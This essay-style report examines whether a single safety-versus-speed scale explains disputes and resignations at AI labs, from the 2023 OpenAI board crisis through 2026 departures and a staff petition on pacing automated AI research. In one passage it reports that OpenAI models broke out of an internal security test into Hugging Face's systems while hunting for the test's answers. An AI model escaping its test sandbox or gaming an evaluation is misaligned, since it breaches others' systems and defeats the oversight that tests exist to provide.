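# Does a single safety-versus-speed axis explain disputes inside AI organizations?

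## The one-axis reading and how to test it

People inside companies that build advanced AI have quarrelled in public since the late 2010s. Founders have left to start rivals, researchers have resigned with open letters, and in November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later. One explanation given for nearly all of these events is a conflict between insiders who want to go carefully and insiders who want to go fast. The general form of this explanation is the one-axis reading, the claim that people's places on a single scale from caution to speed explain which side they take in disputes inside AI organizations. This scale, the safety-speed axis, runs from people ready to delay or limit AI development for the sake of safety to people ready to press ahead.

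Days after the dismissal, The Economist's *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world* described a Silicon Valley divided between "doomers", who think unchecked AI could wipe out humanity and want stricter rules, and "boomers", who play down that fear and stress AI's potential to speed up progress. Other writers call the second group accelerationists. Insiders use much the same scale. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to steer AI systems smarter than people, said on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Anthropic, a rival company, announced in 2026 that it would "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", PBS reported.

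### The labs and their boards

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models of its time. The main ones in this report are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind is Google's AI division, and Elon Musk has merged xAI with his rocket company, SpaceX.

In such a company, the board appoints and removes the chief executive and is responsible for the organization's purpose. The chief executive runs the company, raises money and makes the final decision on most launches. Safety teams study how models could do harm and how to prevent it. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024, led safety work on product launches and on more speculative long-term systems. David Robinson, who resigned in 2026, says he led the writing of the safety reports released with major launches,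 according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). These teams report to management. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI CEO Shifts Responsibilities, Preps ‘Spud’ AI Model* that Altman oversaw OpenAI's safety teams directly until he gave up that role to concentrate on raising capital and building data centers. A safety researcher who objects to a launch is therefore usually disagreeing with a superior, and if argument fails, the remaining options are to go to the board, speak publicly or resign.

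OpenAI's legal structure keeps coming up in its disputes. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that they had also considered a government project, but saw no feasible way to start one, and a venture-backed startup, but didn't want a single for-profit company to hold the superintelligence they hoped to build. Research turned out to cost far more than a nonprofit could raise, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. As a result, in November 2023 the nonprofit's six directors controlled a business in which Microsoft had invested more than $10 billion without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board.

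OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025 but kept the nonprofit in control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company legally required to advance a stated mission and weigh the interests of others besides its shareholders. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors held the rest. Most directors, including Altman, sit on both boards. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across the whole company. Neither its chair, Zico Kolter, nor Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI whom the Foundation added to the committee in September 2026, has a vote on the board of the business. (Alignment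 is the work of keeping AI systems acting on human goals and values.) Not For Private Gain, a group of critics who followed the restructuring, reads the terms as letting the Foundation halt the release of a model. It also notes that the Foundation's right to remove directors of the business, unlike its right to appoint them, is not exclusive.

The organization chart puts a mission above a business, which makes it look a bit too neatly like caution against speed. The Economist described it in nearly those terms. But directors of a nonprofit have duties besides caution, and one of the more basic is to know what their chief executive is doing.

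### How the reading took hold

OpenAI's board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. It gave no example and did not mention the pace of AI development. Within a day, Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) acknowledged that nobody outside knew the full story but traced the root of the conflict to Altman's push to popularize and commercialize AI quickly. Fortune (2023) was more cautious, reporting that "one leading early theory" pointed to strains over OpenAI's nonprofit origins, which overlapped with the industry's split between accelerationists and doomers.

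Better-informed reporting then supported the same reading. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that the dismissal was the culmination of a power struggle between the company's "two ideological extremes", a passage quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*. The software developer Willison (2023) thought their article strongly supported the theory that the whole affair came from a disagreement over whether to prioritize speed to market or safety research. Hao had spent time in OpenAI's offices in 2019, so her account of the camps deserves more weight than guesses made over a weekend. Still, a company can have two camps without their disagreement deciding a particular vote. That distinction had mostly disappeared from coverage by the following year, when Prospect told general readers that the episode appeared to be a debate between two schools of thought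 about AI's dangers.

Some people objected to the two-camp picture at once. Gina Helfrich called it "overly simplistic" in the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, first published on 22 November 2023. She doubts that human-level AI is near, regards talk of extinction as a distraction, and wants regulators to work on present harms such as biased models and the psychological toll on the gig workers who clean up their output. She wants precautions, as doomers do, but rejects most of their reasons and priorities, so she does not fit well on a scale from caution to speed. Bruce Schneier and a co-author had made a related point before the firing, in Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*. They sorted the public argument into people worried about distant catastrophe, people worried about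 present injustice and people worried about national security or profit, and saw the underlying contest as one over power and resources. Crikey complained that commentators who lacked facts about the firing had "jemmied" it into the fight between optimists and doomers.

In *OpenAI #12*, written after the Wall Street Journal published a long reconstruction of the firing, Zvi Mowshowitz went furthest in rejecting the safety explanation, calling it a false narrative that Altman's allies had spread. He thinks the directors were responding to ordinary executive misconduct, though he also thinks worry about "the safety people" helped drive Altman's own attempt to remove a director. Mowshowitz is openly partisan and relies in part on anonymous confirmation. While Helfrich thinks the scale leaves people out, he thinks it was the wrong scale for this dispute, however well it sorts people.

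The Economist's article contains some of the best evidence against its own headline. It reports that Altman seemed to sympathize with both groups, publicly asking for guardrails while pushing OpenAI to build more powerful models. It also reports that the doomers tended to be rich early movers with proprietary models, while the boomers were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and tended to prefer open-source software. If so, a person's place on the safety-speed axis and their commercial interest may lead to the same predictions, and a correct prediction from one is not evidence against the other.

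A further problem is that the labels can sort the industry well and still sort the staff of a single lab badly. They come from a public argument over regulation, where the extremes are a venture capitalist who thinks that slowing AI causes deaths and a philosopher who expects AI to kill everyone. Staff at a frontier lab hold a much narrower range of views, since they have all chosen to work at a company that builds AI. The Economist counted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder, among the worriers, yet he runs one of the fastest-moving labs in the world.

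### The habit in 2026

News coverage applied the one-axis reading again in February 2026, this time without a boardroom crisis, when several well-known people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within days of one another. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* acknowledged that "their exact reasons vary" but described the "throughline" as people responsible for keeping AI safe leaving over ethical concerns. Yet one of those who left objected to advertising in ChatGPT, and two were xAI co-founders who posted friendly farewells. CNN (2026) likewise described a wave of researchers sounding the alarm, but reported further down that Anthropic's Mrinank Sharma had not said why he was leaving and that the xAI founders' reasons were unclear.

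A Chinese example from October 2026 is more revealing because one page summarizes the same people's departures in two different ways. The newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* ("Why have top AI researchers begun to defect from their own companies?"), discussed New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in different years and for different reasons. Some feared that the technology would get out of hand, some opposed military work, and some thought that research on unemployment would go better outside. The newsletter argued that all of them had known the risks from the start, and that what changed was their trust in the companies and their leaders. The digest above the article on the site Huxiu instead gives the "core reason" as fear of runaway technology and of companies that ignore risk to stay ahead. It puts lost trust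 second, as what turned the leavers into public critics.

Later accounts of departures shift in the same direction. In January 2025 Nolan noted in Fortune that Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who left in May 2024, had never publicly criticized the company's approach to safety, though he often spoke about how difficult the problem was. By September 2026 Fortune (2026) was listing him among the safety resignations, saying he left amid disputes over how much priority safety should get. That may be accurate, but nothing he had said publicly by January 2025 establishes it.

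Part of the explanation may be how reporters learn the subject. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which describes the ideological camps, began as a talk for incoming AI journalists. Such a guide is useful to newcomers, but reporters who learn this way may already have the camps in mind before they cover a dispute.

Still, many departures do fit the one-axis reading, and Adler and Jacob Coxon both raised safety concerns themselves. Adler said he was terrified by the pace of development. Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there and about three years at OpenAI. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that he accused AI companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

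### A weak claim and a strong one

Much of the argument about the one-axis reading goes wrong because the term covers two different claims. The weak claim is that disagreements about safety occur inside AI organizations and matter. The cases of Leike, Adler and Coxon are enough to establish this. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs also signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, which is evidence that safety talk at these companies is not only public relations.

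The strong claim is that one scale predicts which side people take in most disputes. Each person has a place on the scale, with higher numbers for greater willingness to press ahead, and each dispute has a threshold. Everyone below the threshold takes the cautious side, and everyone above it takes the other. The threshold can change from one dispute to the next, since a dangerous-looking launch will alarm more people than a minor update, but the order of people on the scale must stay the same.

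People often treat evidence for the weak claim as evidence for the strong one. A researcher's resignation over pace shows that pace can be a reason to resign, but it doesn't show which side her colleagues took, or why, or what the company's last three disputes were about. The strong claim is the one that matters in practice, because anyone who uses the one-axis reading to predict what a board will do next relies on it.

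Defenders of the strong claim have a good reply to the variety of stated reasons. Advertising and military contracts bring in revenue that pays for the race, so a person who quits over advertising may really be objecting to the race. A director who complains about missing information may care mainly because it concerned a safety review. Both suggestions are plausible, and probably right for some people. But if every reason counts as a safety reason once it is traced back far enough, no dispute could count against the reading, and it would predict nothing. Its defenders need a way to tell which disputes are really about safety and which are not.

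### Four tests

The following tests are meant to do that. The examples are invented.

- Prior views: do people's earlier views on pace predict their side? Ana called for a pause two years ago, and this spring she opposes the launch.
- Stable order: does the same ordering of people hold across disputes? Ana is more cautious than Ben about the launch, and again about selling to the military.
- Demands: are the two sides asking for something about pace or precaution? Ana wants three more months of testing, whereas Carl wants to see the minutes of a meeting.
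- Agreement: would the dispute have survived if both sides had agreed about pace? Two founders both want to release in June, and each still wants to be chief executive.

The prior-views test needs evidence from before the dispute, because people make their convictions look more consistent afterward. The evidence must also show whether someone wanted to slow AI down, not only whether they thought it was dangerous. When Coxon resigned, two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier companies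 were also calling for a slowdown that month. So you can't predict from someone's high estimate of the risk whether they will resign, stay and argue, or run the company.

The predictions also have to be more accurate than a simple rule. If 95 of 100 employees back the chief executive, a rule that everyone does is right about 95 of them, so a scale that is right about only 90 doesn't help explain the dispute.

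A stable order along one axis limits how people can split. Five people can divide into two camps in 15 ways, but if they stand in a fixed order along a line, only four of those splits are possible, one for each gap between neighbours. Testing for a stable order takes at least two disputes, because any single split fits a line if you choose the order afterward. Suppose Ana takes the cautious side in the first dispute and the fast side in the second. One axis can explain this if the threshold for taking the fast side is lower in the second dispute. But if Ben moves the opposite way, from fast to cautious, no placing of Ana and Ben on one scale produces both results. Random noise will yield a few such pairs, so one pair doesn't refute the one-axis reading, but many would suggest that some other line of division is at work.

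An open letter that asks for a pause is easy to place on the axis from its demands, but a complaint that mixes safety and speed is harder to place. In an extract from her 2025 account of OpenAI, carried by Slashdot, Hao reports that by mid-2023 Sutskever had come to believe that Altman's behaviour was slowing research and also ruining any chance of sound decisions about safety. Her sources are people familiar with his thinking. If they are right, Sutskever had grievances from both ends of the axis against the same man at the same time. A defender of the one-axis reading could answer that the safety grievance moved him to act, which may be true, but the complaint alone doesn't show it.

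The agreement test considers whether the dispute would still have happened if both sides had agreed on how fast to move. It is the most important of the four tests because it can separate causes that occur together. Suppose the cautious members of a board are also the members to whom the chief executive has lied. Their earlier views will predict their votes perfectly, even though the lying may be the only reason they voted as they did. Nobody can rerun the vote, but other evidence can help. It counts against the one-axis reading if the fight continued after one side gave way on the launch date, if people with the same known views on pace ended up on opposite sides, or if someone who wanted to go faster had made the same complaint. It counts for the reading if the fight ended as soon as the launch was delayed.

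### What the records can show

The tests depend on facts about who wanted what and when. Four kinds of record provide these facts, and each is biased in its own way.

A public resignation statement is good evidence of the reason a person is willing to give publicly, and better evidence when making it requires a sacrifice. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value, though he still held equity in OpenAI. This supports his sincerity, but neither it nor the more than 115 million views of his post shows that he is typical.

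People who leave quietly are missing from this record, and it is hard to say which way their absence biases it. Ordinary job moves are common. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) counts more than 400 former Apple employees at OpenAI alone, and people who change employers for better pay or a better project rarely publish an essay about it. Their silence makes principled exits look more common than they are. Other people are forced to stay silent. Mowshowitz describes past OpenAI secrecy agreements that departing employees could not even mention without risking their equity, and 不懂经 reports that companies may still require a promise not to disparage them as a condition of keeping vested shares. Those terms hide critics, very likely including safety critics. The Algorithmic Bridge asserts that many others have left without publicity for the same reasons as Coxon. Its author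 may know some of them, but the claim about the whole group has no visible support.

Headcounts include some of the people who left without posting anything. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who once worked on long-term risks had gone. This is one critic's estimate, and it is hard to judge how unusual the figure is without the turnover rate for the rest of the company.

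Witnesses who lie under oath risk perjury charges, and a lawsuit can force the release of documents that nobody wrote for the public. The trial between Musk and Altman in the spring of 2026 put memos, emails and text messages from OpenAI's early years on record. These are about the best material for the prior-views test, because the people who wrote them didn't yet know how events would turn out. In an interview reposted by Prophecy Update (2026), Hao said the trial had laid out much of what she had already found in her own reporting. She has an obvious interest in thinking so, but others can compare her reporting with the exhibits.

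Litigants, however, choose what enters the record to help them win. A case about broken promises and ownership will produce many messages on those subjects, and a reader who counts the exhibits could conclude that nobody at the company argued about testing. Some things are also never written down. Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman's dismissal, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that people inside OpenAI felt matters had deliberately been left undocumented.

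Company statements are reliable about titles, dates and voting rights, but much less reliable about motives. After Altman's dismissal in 2023, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo obtained by The Washington Post that the board had not acted over the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices", but because of a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The memo is weaker evidence against the one-axis reading than it first appears, because Lightcap had not made the decision he was explaining, and he was writing to calm employees and reassure anyone else who might read it. The same caution applies when a company's statement would favour the other side of the argument. When OpenAI says that it fired a safety executive for reasons unconnected with her objections to a product, and she calls the stated grounds false, the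 denial is evidence of little more than the position the company is prepared to defend.

Much of what outsiders know about these disputes comes from unnamed sources, some of whom would otherwise stay quiet because of exit agreements or loyalty. Hao has spoken to hundreds of former employees and people close to Altman. But readers can't tell who unnamed sources are, what they want, or how many there are. Mowshowitz regards the Wall Street Journal's reconstruction as confirmation of his own account. He also presumes that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023, was one of the newspaper's sources, though he says he has no private knowledge of this. In his account, she had also supplied many of the complaints on which the board acted. If his guess is right, the newspaper's account and the board's evidence come partly from the same person, so their agreement is weaker evidence than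 it appears.

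## Safety against speed: the disputes it fits best

The dispute that ended with Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 fits the safety-versus-speed axis as well as any at an AI company. OpenAI had set up his superalignment team ten months earlier. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as writing that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its "core priorities" for quite some time before they reached a breaking point. In other posts, which appear in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, he wrote that much more of the company's effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring and societal impact. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, meaning time on the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

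### The promise of 20%

The complaint about compute is easier to check than most complaints in resignation posts, because OpenAI had made a public promise. When it announced the team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The team never got close to that, according to half a dozen sources who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Researchers could ask for more compute between quarterly budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

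Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team. Spread evenly, 20% over four years is 5% a year, and the 1% or 2% that the New Yorker reported falls well short. But the same source could also imagine the team getting 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth, in which case the reported share was on schedule. OpenAI disbanded the team, about 25 people, before its first year was over, so it never reached the fourth. It's hard to see this as anything but low priority, because a company that badly wanted the work done could have settled the terms quickly.

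Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike in public the next day. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to keep increasing with the stakes, and wrote that they did not yet know when new models would meet their bar for release, adding that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". They accepted delay in principle, but on Kahn's account they disagreed with Leike about method, putting much more weight on testing models under development than on working out in theory how to make future ones safe. According to Axios, this was because Altman and OpenAI had come to believe that the best way to a safe future was to get the technology into many people's hands, so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly. Someone who believes this regards early release as a safety measure, so the two sides disagreed about how to achieve safety as well as about how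 much to give up for it. The belief is convenient for a company with products to sell, but that doesn't make it insincere.

Leike's resignation fits the demands test well, since requests for compute and staff time for safety research are requests for precaution. The agreement test is harder to meet, because five of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough political capital to argue for its share. If that is right, the team lacked resources partly because he had lost a fight over who ran the company. One source disagreed and said the team had faced shortages from the start. That account better supports the one-axis reading, because if OpenAI was already denying the team resources before anyone had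 fallen out, its priorities are the more likely explanation.

Outsiders disagreed about what the same events showed. Lawfare thought the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. A commenter at Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, saw little concrete evidence of this beyond the word of people who had been fired or resigned after losing an internal power struggle. Kahn's reporting partly addresses this objection, because a record of refused requests is more concrete than hurt feelings. But his sources were anonymous, and some may have been on the losing side too.

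### The staff who left in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned a month before Leike, after about two years at OpenAI. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) gives the figures behind his claim that nearly half the long-term safety staff had left. Of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, about 16 remained. (OpenAI uses the term for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.) Kokotajlo said nobody had organized the departures and that people were "individually giving up". He suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it, but he couldn't speak for all of them. Some of those who stayed had moved to other teams where they could do similar work.

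Kokotajlo's own reasons are more mixed than the headcount suggests. He wanted more caution and has called the race to AGI reckless. But he also told Goldman that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the boardroom fight, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over which research on risk it was appropriate to publish. He told Vox he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and their ability to handle AGI responsibly. A defender of the single-axis explanation can reasonably treat all of this as one worry, since power and secrecy matter most to someone who thinks the product could be catastrophic. The timing supports that reading, because Kokotajlo's doubts began before the boardroom fight, and he regrets not having left then.

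Goldman names eight people who left in the months around Leike's exit. By July 2026 at least three of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Steven Bills and Todor Markov, were working at Anthropic, as was Leike. A fourth, the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. The scale predicts the moves to Anthropic well, since people who wanted more caution went to the company with the stronger reputation for it. But Anthropic also builds frontier models, and it gained some of the field's most experienced researchers, who wanted more caution but were still willing to help a more cautious company compete.

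### A petition with room for everyone

The largest public display of concern about pace came two years later, when the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026. Press reports differ on the number of signatories only because it kept rising. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The next day Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224, and by 2 August Willison (2026) gave 1,324.

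Days before the petition, OpenAI models had broken out of an internal security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the models were looking for the test's answers. The petition's signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Their one request was that the US government support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

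The share of employees who signed at each company follows the order that the safety-speed axis would predict. Mowshowitz reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask, who divided the number of names on the website from each company by its staff count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The LinkedIn counts are rough, and signing is less risky at a company whose chief executive has also signed. Still, the threefold gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is large, and it is some of the better numerical evidence that the labs differ as their reputations suggest.

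The list separates individuals much less clearly. It includes Coxon and Robinson, who would resign within about two months, and Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who would stay at Anthropic. It also includes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of the base models behind Claude. Some signers left comments that differ more than the shared text suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to survive. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down in reserve. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want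 the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced.

Mowshowitz, who supports the petition, regards this breadth as good drafting. People could sign if they wanted the means to slow down, whatever they thought about when to use them. Nate Soares, of the research institute MIRI, thinks the drafters achieved this breadth by playing down the danger, and objects in particular to an opening that presents AI as a good thing in need of some care. Both may be right, but such a broad petition is poor evidence of which side a signer is on. OpenAI and Anthropic each endorsed the text as companies, so an employee who signed was not thereby opposing anyone in charge. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Altman's name was missing, but he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war*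 reports that he wants the government to control both the tools and the decisions.

### Robinson and Coxon

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI at the start of October 2026 may fit the safety-versus-speed axis better than any other dispute. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) ("An OpenAI veteran's resignation letter reveals the truth Altman least wants to admit"), he had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, finding problems and then improving its guardrails. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny), and he thought the failures were growing with the models' abilities. He wanted AI companies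 to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs.

That is close to the disagreement of 2024. Altman and Brockman had defended a tight feedback loop between building and testing, and Robinson, after watching the loop from inside for three and a half years, thought it had stopped being safe. The same argument continued for two years even though everyone on the cautious side changed, which is good evidence of a lasting division at OpenAI. Robinson's demands are also almost entirely about precaution. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and making sure its models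 did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week, Constantin reports, it shelved the launch of a model that had failed its own safety tests. One cancelled launch would hardly have satisfied Robinson, who according to 凤凰网 blamed the company's culture more than particular rules, but a complaint about a culture of hurrying is still about speed.

Jacob Coxon is a harder case because, until he resigned from Anthropic, his work made models more capable. At OpenAI and then Anthropic, he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its general abilities from enormous amounts of data. Someone using the prior-views test in early 2026 might have put him near the fast end of the scale because of his job. His signature on the July petition would have been weak evidence against that placement, since 533 Anthropic employees were on the saved list, including Joseph, the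 head of pretraining.

Coxon announced his departure on Tuesday 8 September 2026, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Revkin (2026) reproduced the full post that evening in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. It criticizes OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, a distinction missing from the line about "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but race anyway, because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business launching. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, which he thought the Hugging Face attack had made more likely, and he said that preventing a global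 race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

Coxon left, but Hubinger and Marks, who both lead safety teams, stayed even though they strongly agreed with him about the danger. Nolan reports that Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Marks wrote that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them toward better behaviour.

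### The argument for staying in the race

They are more likely to disagree about Anthropic's argument for building the technology it warns about, at least as Coxon, Marks and Nolan describe it. The argument has four premises, and a person can reject any one of them while accepting the rest.

The argument starts from the claim that somebody will build superhuman AI soon whether or not Anthropic takes part. Marks's point about competitors rests on the same assumption, and the petition's signers describe the same trap among countries. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the game theory term for a situation in which each player does better by pressing on whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everybody stop. The objection is that people could change this situation. Coxon thinks agreements between the labs are within reach, and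 he asks researchers why they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If enough researchers believe the race is inevitable, their belief helps to make it so.

The next claim is that Anthropic would handle the technology more responsibly than whoever would otherwise get there first. Coxon partly concedes this, since he thinks Anthropic's staff understand the stakes better than OpenAI's. But every company in the race has reasons to believe this about itself. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company, so it was no surprise when companies concluded that winning the race would be good for humanity. He was talking about OpenAI, and the history supports him. Axios notes that OpenAI's founders thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy builder of AGI than Google. A few years later, some of their own staff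 left to found Anthropic. The claim could still be true of Anthropic, but a lab's staff believing it about their own lab is only weak evidence.

The argument also assumes that the careful company can use its position as leader to make the technology safe. Hubinger's remark weakens that assumption more than Coxon's whole post does. Anthropic may have the best chance of any company, but without a plan for aligning superintelligence, that chance may still be poor. There is also some doubt about whether a company in a race can give up any of its lead to work on safety. In comments on the petition, Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint to head off new risks every few months, and his colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety gets momentary attention before everyone returns to the race. The usual reply, which is plausible but very hard to measure,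 is that a leading lab also gains knowledge and is listened to in Washington, and would lose both by dropping out.

Finally, the good that Anthropic does by competing has to outweigh the harm it does by making everyone hurry. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless rival wins the race and 12% if Anthropic does. If Anthropic stays out, the rival wins and the risk is 20%. If Anthropic competes and wins half the time, the average risk is 16%, plus whatever the extra hurry adds. If the hurry adds two percentage points, the total is 18% and Anthropic should compete. If it adds six, the total is 22% and Anthropic should stay out. In general, competing makes sense when the chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in risk between a careless winner and a careful one, is larger than the risk added by the hurry. Two people could agree on the 20% and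 the 12% and still disagree about whether to compete, because nobody knows how to estimate the risk that the hurry adds.

The same sum shows that greater fear of AI need not push people toward the cautious end of the safety-speed axis. If hurrying still adds six points but the two dangers double, to 40% and 24%, staying out means a risk of 40%, while competing means an average of 32% plus six, or 38%. On these figures, the more frightened person should race and the less frightened one should not. Hurrying would probably add more risk in a more dangerous world, so this isn't a general rule. Still, the example makes it less puzzling that, as Marks observes, the most senior people at AI companies are also the most concerned.

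Coxon has two replies that the arithmetic leaves out. First, an agreement could be better than either competing or staying out, and he thinks a company should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before it rushes alignment. Second, even if the arithmetic favoured Anthropic, he would object to a private company making the bet on everyone's behalf. A person could hold the second view while thinking AI fairly safe, or while wanting an elected government to build it quickly.

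### Three questions and a two-by-two

"Safety versus speed" therefore combines at least three questions: how dangerous AI is, whether one company should slow down when its rivals won't, and whether a worried person has more influence inside a lab or outside it. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks give similar answers about the danger. There is less evidence about their views on slowing down alone than the publicity suggests. Coxon condemned the decision to race, but he asked for coordination, and Hubinger and Marks have signed a petition that asks for much the same. The clearest difference between Coxon, who left, and Hubinger and Marks, who stayed, is over whether to work inside a lab or outside it.

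Hubinger's job gives him a reason to stay at Anthropic that has little to do with speed. In *evhub's shortform*, he writes that a core responsibility of his team is finding places where Anthropic might be making a safety mistake. He invites outsiders to send criticism, and notes that he has already heard "Anthropic should just shut down". Elsewhere he writes that he thinks Anthropic is very good, and warns readers to discount this because he works there. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written in favour of restraining AI development for safety's sake, left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. Tech Brew (2026) reports that another Anthropic researcher told the New Yorker he often wonders if "maybe we should just stop". Kokotajlo thinks he probably did some good inside OpenAI but wishes he had left sooner.

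These choices don't exclude one another. Hubinger and Marks made their starkest public statements in answer to Coxon's post, so his leaving gave the people who stayed an occasion to speak. Leike moved to a different lab. A decision to resign may also depend on savings, family, a visa or affection for colleagues. Someone who reads resignations as positions on the safety-speed axis will mistake much of this for opinion about AI.

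Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, was OpenAI's interim chief executive for about three days during the boardroom fight, before Altman's return. Soon afterward, in an interview with Segan, *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, he sorted the factions in the public argument by two questions: how much AI will change, and whether to speed it up or hold it back.

| | AI is no bigger than other technologies | AI will change the world |
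|---|---|---|
| Speed up | Techno-optimists, such as the investor Marc Andreessen | Effective accelerationists in the original sense, who would accept machines replacing people |
| Slow down or regulate | Critics of big technology companies | People who fear extinction, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky |

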